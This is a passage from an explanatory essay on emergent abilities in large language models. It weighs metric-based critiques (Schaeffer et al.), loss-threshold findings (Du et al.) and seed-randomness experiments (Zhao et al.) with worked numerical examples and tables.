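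Opposing trends inside one benchmark might even produce the flat stretch that makes an ability look emergent. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option. On the easiest questions, performance rose with scale, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest it fell and then rose. Invented numbers show how these could cancel out:

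| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 25% | 35% | 30% | 60% |
| Hard questions | 25% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The average score stays flat across three models and then doubles, even though performance on both kinds of question changes throughout. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern in six benchmarks, including Persian questions and arithmetic.

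Their sorting method may have created part of the pattern. They called a question hard if models below the threshold gave its correct answer a low probability. Very small models spread their probability almost evenly over the options. As models grow, they concentrate it on particular answers, some right and some wrong, even if they rely only on superficial cues. Sorting the questions afterwards by those same results will produce an "easy" group that rises and a "hard" group that falls. This does not explain the later dip on easy questions, or why both groups improve in the largest models.

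One of Wu and Lo's examples is also weaker than it looks. The question is what heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. They argue that small models missed the "doesn't", because on average the models gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy" and only 18% to the right answer. But the models gave another 29% to "cold to hot ever", which is wrong for a different reason.

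### What the thresholds depend on

A proper test of whether scale causes an ability would change the scale and hold everything else fixed. These charts come from models that companies built for other purposes. Even within a family, more than one thing changed. The number of training tokens also more than doubled between the 29-billion and 68-billion-parameter LaMDA models, where arithmetic appears. Between families, the training text, the architecture and how numbers were split into tokens all differed, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that comparing families by compute can mislead. Question-answering in Persian emerged only with both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters.

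Developers usually train each large model only once. A second run with a different random seed might show scores rising sharply at a different model size, and a chart with one run per size cannot show how much that size would vary. So a figure such as 10^23 FLOP is the training compute at which an ability first appeared among the models that existed in 2022, under one way of testing. Some of the jumps may also look sudden because the scoring rules give no credit for partial progress.

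The original benchmarks are now of little use for settling these questions with newer models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, and later frontier models score so close to the maximum that the test hardly separates them. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published a harder replacement for a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks because the best models were close to full marks. Developers of frontier models seldom report Word in Context scores. The new models are also hard to add to the 2022 charts, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute and newer models' scores also depend on reinforcement learning and on extra computation while they answer.

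## The same outputs scored with different metrics

Anyone who has a model's outputs can rescore them with a different metric and check whether a jump remains. Schaeffer and colleagues did this in 2023 and argued that many of the jumps on the 2022 charts came from the scoring. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

Schaeffer and his colleagues defined an emergent ability more narrowly than Wei's group, to mean a sharp and unpredictable change in a model family's outputs on a particular task as the models get larger. They accepted that larger models do better, but doubted that the improvement is abrupt.

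### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose that the right answer to a question has L tokens (L stood for loss in the scaling law, but here it is a length). Suppose also that a model gets each token right with probability p, whatever happens with the other tokens. Exact match gives credit only if all L tokens are right, so the expected score is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact-match accuracy = p^L

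Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. If the answer has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so

expected token errors = L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact-match accuracy (p^5) | Expected token errors, 5(1 − p) |
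|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, and an answer counts as correct only when every token is right, accuracy rises unevenly as p increases. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one error on average and adds 14 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one error on average, but adds 42 points. With longer answers, the rise starts at a higher p and is steeper. For 50 tokens, accuracy is 0.5% when p is 0.9, 8% when p is 0.95 and 61% when p is 0.99.

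The formula also connects accuracy to loss, because the loss on a token is −log p and so p^L equals e^(−L × loss per token). Suppose five models each have ten times the parameters of the one before, and their loss per answer token starts at 1.6 and halves at every step, which is an exact power law. On five-token answers, their accuracy would be 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%, while their expected errors would fall from 4.0 to 2.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5. But if a developer trained only the first, second and fifth models, a chart of their accuracy would show two scores near zero followed by one above 60%.

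The assumption that tokens succeed or fail independently matters a lot. A model that gets half its answers entirely right and the other half entirely wrong has a p of 0.5, but its exact-match accuracy is 50% instead of the 3% that independence would predict. Exact match would not distort the performance of such a model. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the assumption is false but defend it as an approximation that gives curves of the right shape.

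GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition rose from under 1% to 8% and then 80%. If each answer is treated as three independent digits, the cube roots of these scores give the success rate per digit, which rises much more steadily, from under 22% to 43% and then 93%. The formula could therefore explain much of the jump, but this calculation doesn't confirm it, because taking cube roots would flatten any curve of this kind. Confirming it requires measuring the separate digits.

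### Small tests and apparent zeros

A test with 100 questions cannot record a score between 0 and 1%. If a model has a 0.3 chance of getting each token right and answers have five tokens, it will get about one answer in 410 right. On 100 questions it would score zero 78% of the time, and the chart would show it as no better than a model that could not do the task at all. The test would need about 1,200 questions for a 95% chance of recording at least one right answer. This problem is worst with exact match, which requires every token to be right and so makes the success rate on answers much lower than the success rate on tokens.

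In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured very low success rates another way. They had the model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 attempts, instead of adding questions. If the first success came on attempt 400, they estimated the success rate as 1 in 400. They trained models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that success rates, some as low as about 1 in 100,000, improved steadily with model size.

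One of Hu and colleagues' tasks was Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from a string of emoji. Wei's group had listed it as an ability that emerged with PaLM. Hu and colleagues' 2.4-billion-parameter model got it right about 0.26% of the time, and the smaller models scored lower, along a regular curve. Their method overstates very low rates because it stops sampling right after a success. When it stops at the first success, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 is estimated on average as about 7 in 1,000. Even so, an estimate above zero means the model got the answer right at least once.

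Some abilities that seemed absent in small models were present but very rarely produced a correct answer. A success rate of 0.26% is useless to someone who needs one reliable answer, but it can help when a program can easily check answers, as with code that must pass a test, because the user can keep trying until one works.

Hu and colleagues accepted the argument about small tests but rejected the argument for changing the metric. They wrote that a smooth metric cannot explain a sudden rise in exact match, which is what evaluators care about. They also found a pattern that p^L does not explain. On five of eight tasks that ask a model to follow odd patterns from a few examples, improvement accelerated as models grew, beyond what a power law in the loss would allow.

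They proved that multiplying the success rates of several steps cannot cause this speed-up if each step follows its own power law. The easy steps soon approach 100%, and the hardest step then limits the whole task, so progress slows. The evidence for the speed-up is weak, since each task had only 20 questions and the models were small. Wei's group had also listed these tasks as smoothly improving, so judging by eye and fitting a formula can lead to different conclusions about what is sudden.

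### Re-scoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, the task that had made GPT-3 the standard example of emergence. They gave GPT-3-family models two solved examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, performance on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual.

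They then generated more test questions. Every model now scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor for each extra digit in the answer. This is the strongest part of the experiment because the formula predicts specifically how length affects accuracy, and the measurements could have contradicted it. A smoother curve alone is weaker evidence, since changing the metric will often produce one.

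The evidence that the re-scored curve is smooth is weaker. OpenAI offered only four model sizes at the time, of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the re-scored curve has the same weakness as the 2022 charts. Digits are also an imperfect stand-in for tokens. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's vocabulary can represent "123" as one token, two or three, so the L in the formula need not equal the number of digits.

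### Counting metrics in BIG-Bench

Google's PaLM and DeepMind's models were not open to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears at some scale, it should show up under every reasonable metric. BIG-Bench tasks used 39 metrics as their main score. At most five of these showed possible emergence by the breakthroughness formula, and only four did in the list that Wei's group made by hand. More than 92% of the hand-labelled cases used exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and none otherwise.

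The 92% is meaningful only when compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If that share were also nine in ten, nine in ten emergent tasks would use them whatever the cause of emergence. Counting metrics instead of tasks does not solve this problem, because a metric used by only one or two tasks has little chance to show a jump. Several of the 39 metrics also measure gender bias or fairness, where nobody would expect an ability to appear.

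Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that with so many tasks, metrics and model families, some jumps would appear by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. Either number is large enough for the warning to hold, but it applies much less to a jump that several model families share than to one found by searching all the combinations.

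Wei's group anticipated part of the argument in 2022. They re-scored three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers using metrics that give partial credit, and performance still jumped at the same model scale. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that two of these metrics are also harsh. BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference answer, gives zero if no run of four words matches, so even a perfect three-word answer scores zero. In their simulations, ROUGE, which measures the longest matching sequence, dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

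This is a fair reply for BLEU and ROUGE, and it shows that partial credit alone does not make a metric gradual. They gave no such analysis of the third metric, BLEURT, which uses a trained model to imitate human ratings.

### Jumps made to order in image models

Researchers had not reported abrupt new abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create some by changing the metric. They trained a series of small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the networks appeared to suddenly gain the ability to rebuild images.

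The researchers also changed the metric for networks that read two kinds of handwriting. The networks got steadily better at recognising single characters, but seemed to acquire a sudden ability when they were scored on getting several in a row right. As with tokens, the probabilities multiply, so a network that recognises 90% of digits will get five in a row right 59% of the time.

These experiments show that a metric can make steady improvement look like a jump. The experimenters chose the cut-offs to produce a jump, so the experiments cannot show that this happened in any particular language-model result.

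### Multiple-choice questions

Several of the best-known examples, including MMLU and Word in Context, are multiple-choice tests. Choosing an option doesn't require a long string of correct tokens, so p^L cannot explain those jumps. Wei's group made this objection in 2022, before the critique appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice grade has a threshold. On a question with two options, a model's score goes from zero to full marks when the probability it gives the right option rises from 49% to 51%.

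Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete training for a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle shoots up as the height passes one metre. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the same idea in a formula:

A = P(Z > τ)

A is the benchmark score, Z is an underlying quantity that improves gradually, and τ is the threshold.

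A threshold explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump on a whole benchmark. Different questions will usually cross the threshold at different model sizes, so the average score rises more smoothly. Suppose Z follows a bell curve across the questions, and its average moves from one unit below the threshold to one unit above it. With a standard deviation of two units, the share of questions above the threshold rises only from 31% to 69%. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a unit, it rises from almost none to almost all. The benchmark score jumps only if the questions become answerable at about the same scale, and the threshold does not explain why they would.

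Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and re-scored the outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so lower is better. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 49% scores 0.26, and one that gives it 51% scores 0.24.

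A model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at identifying the right answer. A model that picks one of two options at random and gives it 90% probability scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.41. A model that gives both options 50% scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the second model does much better, but only because it is less overconfident.

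Wei and colleagues examined LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks and found that, as small models grew, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together. They attributed this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. At a certain scale, a gap opened in favor of the right answers, and accuracy rose at the same time. One of the tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy. Still, the smooth improvement at small scale may have come from models becoming less overconfident, and they may have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones only later.

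A better continuous metric for such tasks would compare the right answer with the wrong ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer's group later studied how the probabilities of incorrect answers make abilities hard to predict.

### Smooth curves and forecasts

A smooth curve drawn after the models are trained does not show that their scores could have been predicted. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under softer metrics but says this matters most if the soft metric can predict scores on the hard one. His group had found that loss was falling in models that still scored near chance, but they could not use this to make that prediction.

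Not all the loss curves were smooth. On the three tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues saw an "elbow" in the loss where the scores rose sharply. Wei's clearest case is converting text from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink. Du and colleagues also found that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point", as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025).

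Wei also considers the objection that any jump would look gradual if enough intermediate models were tested. He grants that it might, but replies that the rise still could not be predicted from the flat part of the curve. This is the practical problem for a developer with a fixed set of model sizes. He writes that some abilities could not be predicted even from models with half the compute.

A developer could use the p^L formula to forecast a larger model's accuracy by measuring p in small models, extrapolating it to the larger one and raising the result to the power L. This might work well for short answers, but for long ones a small error in p becomes a large error in accuracy. Suppose the developer forecasts that the larger model will get 99% of tokens right on 100-token answers. The formula gives an accuracy of 37%, but accuracy will be 22% if p turns out to be 98.5%, and 61% if it is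 99.5%. Even a forecast of p that is within half a percentage point can leave the developer unable to predict whether the model will usually succeed.

A developer also has to know what the steps are. Windows on Theory argues that many real tasks require success at several smaller ones together, and that people may not know how to break a task down until something has solved it. In that case, a developer who accurately predicted a new model's loss would still not know which tasks the model will be able to do.

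Some people drew stronger conclusions despite these difficulties. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the researchers' own university, told readers not to worry about stumbling into artificial general intelligence and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming". Nothing in the experiments supports that, because they only re-scored existing models and involved no predictions about future ones.

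In a May 2023 draft, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published paper, they wrote more cautiously that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that others might emerge abruptly. They also warned in the limitations section against reading the paper as "claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities".

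The critique is most convincing for exact-match scoring of answers several tokens long, where it explains how the metric can produce a jump and correctly predicted the effect of answer length. It is weaker for multiple-choice tests. In both cases, a steep curve under a harsh metric is no longer good evidence that anything changed abruptly inside a model, so anyone claiming such a change needs other evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump persists with a continuous score, with easy and hard questions analyzed separately, and with different prompts, and then looking for a mechanism inside the network.

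### Which metric matters to a user

Even where the critique is right about sharpness, the harsh metric may be the one that matters to users. In Wei's example, a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for a nearly correct answer. Token edit distance is also an odd measure of nearness, because it gives 37 and 98 the same credit. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether those preferences have thresholds.

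Which metric matters to a user probably depends on who checks the work. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the model works alone and one mistake ruins the result, the user cares about p^20. Raising p from 90% to 99% lifts the success rate from 12% to 82%, which makes the job worth handing over. If a person checks and corrects every step, the user cares about the expected number of corrections, 20(1 − p). The same improvement cuts that from two per job to 0.2, which saves more time, but the model was already saving some. So the same model could seem to gain an ability suddenly when it works alone and improve gradually when someone supervises it.

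Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this arithmetic to defend spending on larger models. They ask how many steps H a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run drops to s. Setting p^H = s gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a job of about 7 steps. At 99% the job can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to the model's score on a test of single steps, but it could finish jobs ten times as long. If customers pay by the length of the job, returns that look small on a short test could be large in practice.

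They tested this with a deliberately easy task. The model received a list of common words, each with a number, and at every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. The larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, although no model family had more than four sizes. This supports the idea that single-step tests can hide a benefit of scale.

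In the experiment, accuracy per turn declined as the job went on, which the formula doesn't account for. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy declined partly because the text grew longer and partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers put wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier turns, its later answers got worse. Larger models were less affected by long text but were still prone to repeat their errors.

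Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. In a separate test, the researchers looked for the longest sum a model could complete in one turn at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude one in about 1,900. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish the resulting per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%.

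This is some evidence that gradual improvement can be worth paying for, but it does not show that larger training runs are the best way to get it. Much of the gain came from training models to reason and letting them use more compute while answering. A short conventional program could also do the task without a mistake, so a customer would have no reason to pay for a language model to do it. Sinha and colleagues say success on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs, where a model also has to plan the steps and can sometimes go back and fix an error.

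## Training many models under controlled conditions

Researchers can avoid the main weaknesses of the 2022 charts by training models themselves. Some have held the training text and architecture fixed while varying the size and length of the run. Others have repeated one run many times, changing only the random seed.

### Scores plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule, which avoided the fault in Kaplan's early scaling law. They also trained two models, of 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, on 3 trillion tokens, and a third, of 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 trillion. All the models used the same tokeniser, basic architecture and text, which was four parts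 English to one part Chinese.

The researchers tested the models on 12 datasets, six in each language, ranging from trivia to maths word problems. When they plotted scores against pre-training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses matched. The curves for different sizes separated on most tasks when the researchers plotted scores against compute instead.

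On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (maths word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Models of all three sizes in the long runs followed this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed size threshold. By the 6ND rule, the 1.5-billion-parameter run used about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 used 2.3 × 10^22 and did no better than guessing on MMLU. The two models had different training text, but the smaller one, with about a ninth of the parameters, was starting to score above chance with a similar amount of compute.

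The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the total of more than 30 models suggests. The bend in the curves comes from only three runs, because the 28 shorter runs all stayed close to chance on these four datasets. The agreement between the datasets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two are exams and the other two are the same maths problems in different languages. Repeating the experiment would be expensive, since the 32-billion-parameter run alone used 2,048 graphics chips for 20 days.

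### The threshold under continuous metrics

Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring method had produced the bend, as Schaeffer's group had argued for other tasks. They re-scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This probability also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold.

The Brier score needed more care, because it began improving earlier, and it can improve simply because a model becomes less overconfident. Du's version adds up the squared errors on all the options of a question. A model that ignores the question and gives each of four options 25% scores

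(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Du's group therefore counted only scores below 0.75 as progress, and their models did not get there until the loss reached the threshold.

They also reinterpreted the LaMDA results in which Schaeffer's group had made jumps disappear. They suspected that the group had divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. This reading of the chart is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how Schaeffer's group calculated the scores.

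The two GSM8K datasets did not get the same check. Their metric was exact match on the final answer, and a word problem takes several steps, so the flat stretch could still result from multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right.

The bend on MMLU might also come from the answer format. A model has to know the material, but it also has to learn to reply with one of the listed options, and it may learn that quite suddenly. Du's results suggest that format is not the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension test with a similar multiple-choice prompt, improved from the start. The researchers attributed the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer and MMLU does not.

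### An ability defined by loss

Du and colleagues proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the threshold and chance performance counts as zero, then

score = f(L) when L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss L falls. Under this definition, a size threshold is a by-product of how long the developer trains. With the number of tokens held fixed, loss depends on size as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

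N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

L∞ includes the penalty for limited data, so more tokens lower it and the threshold size shrinks. The 2022 Chinchilla constants show how much this can matter, even though later work corrected them. Suppose that an ability needs a loss of 2.1:

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 126 billion | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| 300 billion | 10.5 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 |
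| 1 trillion | 3.5 billion | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| 3 trillion | 2.0 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 |

The same ability would seem to emerge at 126 billion parameters in one laboratory and at 2 billion in another. Compute varies only about fourfold, so it predicts emergence much better than size does, though still only roughly. But under this formula, a model with fewer than about 650 million parameters could never reach a loss of 2.1, however much text it was trained on.

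Like the 2022 definition, the new one gives no reason to expect another threshold below the lowest loss reached so far. Du's group wrote that it is "not guaranteed that new tipping points emerge in larger scales". They also worried that companies would take the paper as a reason to build larger models, which would waste compute.

### Why 2.2 means nothing on another corpus

A loss of 2.2 has no special meaning for a model trained on different text, partly because loss per token depends on the tokeniser. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 50, but one tokeniser splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. The first model has a loss of 2.0 per token and the second 2.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the passage removes this difference, but the result still depends on the text, since some kinds of writing are easier to predict than others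 and a model learns different things from each.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on the correct answers to test questions. They compared the two losses in more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from their own models of about 400 million parameters and some from models that others had released. Changing the training text shifted the relation a great deal, while changing the model's size, the optimiser settings or the length of text it could read at once made almost no difference.

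Four of their models show the pattern after training on about 8 billion tokens each. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba is a different architecture that keeps a running summary of the text it has processed. FineWeb-Edu and C4 are both collections of web pages, but FineWeb-Edu favours educational ones.

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct test answers |
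|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

All four models are about equally good at predicting general text. Swapping the architecture changes the loss on test answers by at most 0.16, while swapping the training text changes it by at least 0.74. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that two models trained on the same data to the same loss will perform similarly on tests, even if their architectures differ.

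"Perform" here refers to loss on the correct answer. A Mamba model never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, but its loss on the correct answers fell along a smooth curve, as it did on easier tests. This result supports Du's claim that models with equal loss have equal ability, but it cannot show when a falling loss will lead to correct answers.

The rule seems to hold under some changes to the data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of up to 600 million parameters on text that they repeated or had another model paraphrase. Test scores still followed a single curve when plotted against loss on fresh text from the same source.

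Models with the same pre-training loss can differ in ability when their designs differ. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied models in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, known as experts, so most of the parameters are unused on any given token. All the models were trained on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily lowered the pre-training loss and improved scores on trivia and common-sense questions, but scores on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, improved only up to a point and then got worse. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more of their parameters on each token did better at the maths.

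This matters because GSM8K is one of the four datasets on which Du's group found the threshold, and many leading models now use mixture-of-experts architectures. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra compute while answering closed the gap in Nakamura's experiments. A loss threshold measured on one architecture may therefore be wrong for another, at least for reasoning.

### One training run repeated with hundreds of seeds

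Du's group trained each combination of size and data once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training with different random seeds to see how the results would change. They first used models small enough to train in a few hours. For addition, they trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For counting from one number to another, they trained the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. At every model size, they used 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting.

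At many model sizes, some training runs produced models that could handle the longer problems and others almost completely failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of addition runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped, because at some size the successes began to outnumber the failures.

A researcher who trained only one model per size could have drawn very different conclusions depending on the seed. On the counting task, the models trained with seed 93 showed a sharp breakthrough, while those trained with seed 205 improved almost linearly. Seed 93 does not itself favour breakthroughs, because the same seed gives unrelated starting values in models of different sizes, which makes each chart a series of separate draws.

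In an invented example with four model sizes, a failing run always scores 5%. Larger models succeed more often, and their successful runs also score higher.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Score of a successful run | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Average score over many runs | 10% | 21% | 38% | 61% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 60% | 75% |

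The average rises at every step, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 60%. If a laboratory trains one model at each size, the chance of two failures followed by two successes is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 23%, and the chart would show a jump between the second and third sizes. The chance of a single clean jump at any of the three steps is 54%. There is a 4% chance that every run succeeds, which gives a straight line from 30% to 75%. In most of the remaining cases, a larger model does worse than a smaller one.

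The counting task produced a real case of this last kind. As the researchers widened the networks, average accuracy fell and then recovered because the chance of a successful run did the same. Average accuracy among successful runs rose throughout. Some of the U-shaped curves in larger language models could have the same cause, but nobody can tell from one run per size.

### Whether the clusters are real

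Exact-match scoring could in principle create two clusters out of runs that differ only slightly. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues scored each sum by the highest loss on any one of its tokens, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. They used the highest loss rather than the average because one wrong digit makes a 40-digit sum wrong but would hardly affect the average. The addition runs still formed two clusters.

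The researchers then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5. To avoid training it from scratch for every run, they took the finished model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

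Blind guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero means that the model did not reply with a valid option. The clusters mostly separate models that relearned the answer format from models that did not, and many of the successful runs showed little knowledge of the subjects. Relearning the format is a much simpler ability than passing an exam, but the result fits the suspicion that format causes part of the sudden rise on MMLU. The runs at 10% still split into clusters when measured by a continuous loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test found less than a 0.1% probability of such a split arising from a single cluster.

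An experiment on grammar shows that a model can fail a task even when it has enough capacity to succeed. Small models were trained to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary, which is correct English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences that tell the two apart. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they always moved the first auxiliary.

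### Does loss or luck decide?

The two sets of results seem to conflict. Du's group found that models with equal loss have equal ability. In the Qwen experiment, however, the distribution of training losses across the 80 runs had one smooth hump, while the distribution of MMLU results did not. Some runs could answer multiple-choice questions, and others with nearly the same training loss could not answer them at all.

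The simplest way to reconcile these findings is to treat loss as setting the probability of success. Nearly every run fails when loss is far above the threshold and succeeds when it is far below, but in between the outcome depends on the seed. Zhao's results with larger models suggest this. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around chance or better. Du's three long runs may all have had loss low enough to make success very likely. They could also have been lucky, since even if each had only a 70% chance of success, all three would succeed 34% of the time.

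Timing may account for some of the difference. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Models of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. A run counted as a failure might therefore have succeeded with more training. Du's group saved a checkpoint only about every 43 billion tokens, so shorter delays would not have shown up on their curves.

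The tasks also differ. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text like its training text, while Zhao's addition and counting tests use longer problems than any in training. A model can do well at the familiar lengths without learning a method that works for longer ones. In the counting experiment, every one-layer model was almost perfect at the training lengths but failed at 60 numbers.

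### What is left of the size threshold

Both results weaken the claim that an ability "appears at 100 billion parameters." If ability depends on loss, a developer can reach the same threshold by training a smaller model on more text. If success is partly random, the size at which an ability first appears on a chart depends on which runs happened to succeed.

The results still support a weaker claim, that the addition task requires a minimum model size. Zhao and colleagues found that no run below a certain size could do the task, and that a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width instead. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens.) Most runs at that size still failed, and the typical run succeeded only in larger models, so a chart with one run per size would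 probably have put the threshold too high.

This finding both weakens and supports the argument that new abilities need scale. A developer who wants one particular ability might get it by training a small model several times and keeping the best. With a 20% chance of success per run, that would take five runs on average, which could cost less than one much larger run. But customers want a model with many abilities at once. If there were ten, each with an independent 20% chance, a single run would produce all of them about once in 10 million attempts. At 99% each, it would do so 90% of the time. Nobody in these studies measured whether the chances are independent, but if they are even roughly so, one benefit of a larger run is that it produces the full set of abilities more reliably.

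Randomness also weakens safety tests on smaller models. If one model lacks a dangerous ability only by chance, testing it shows little about whether the next model of the same size will have that ability.

### From small models to frontier runs

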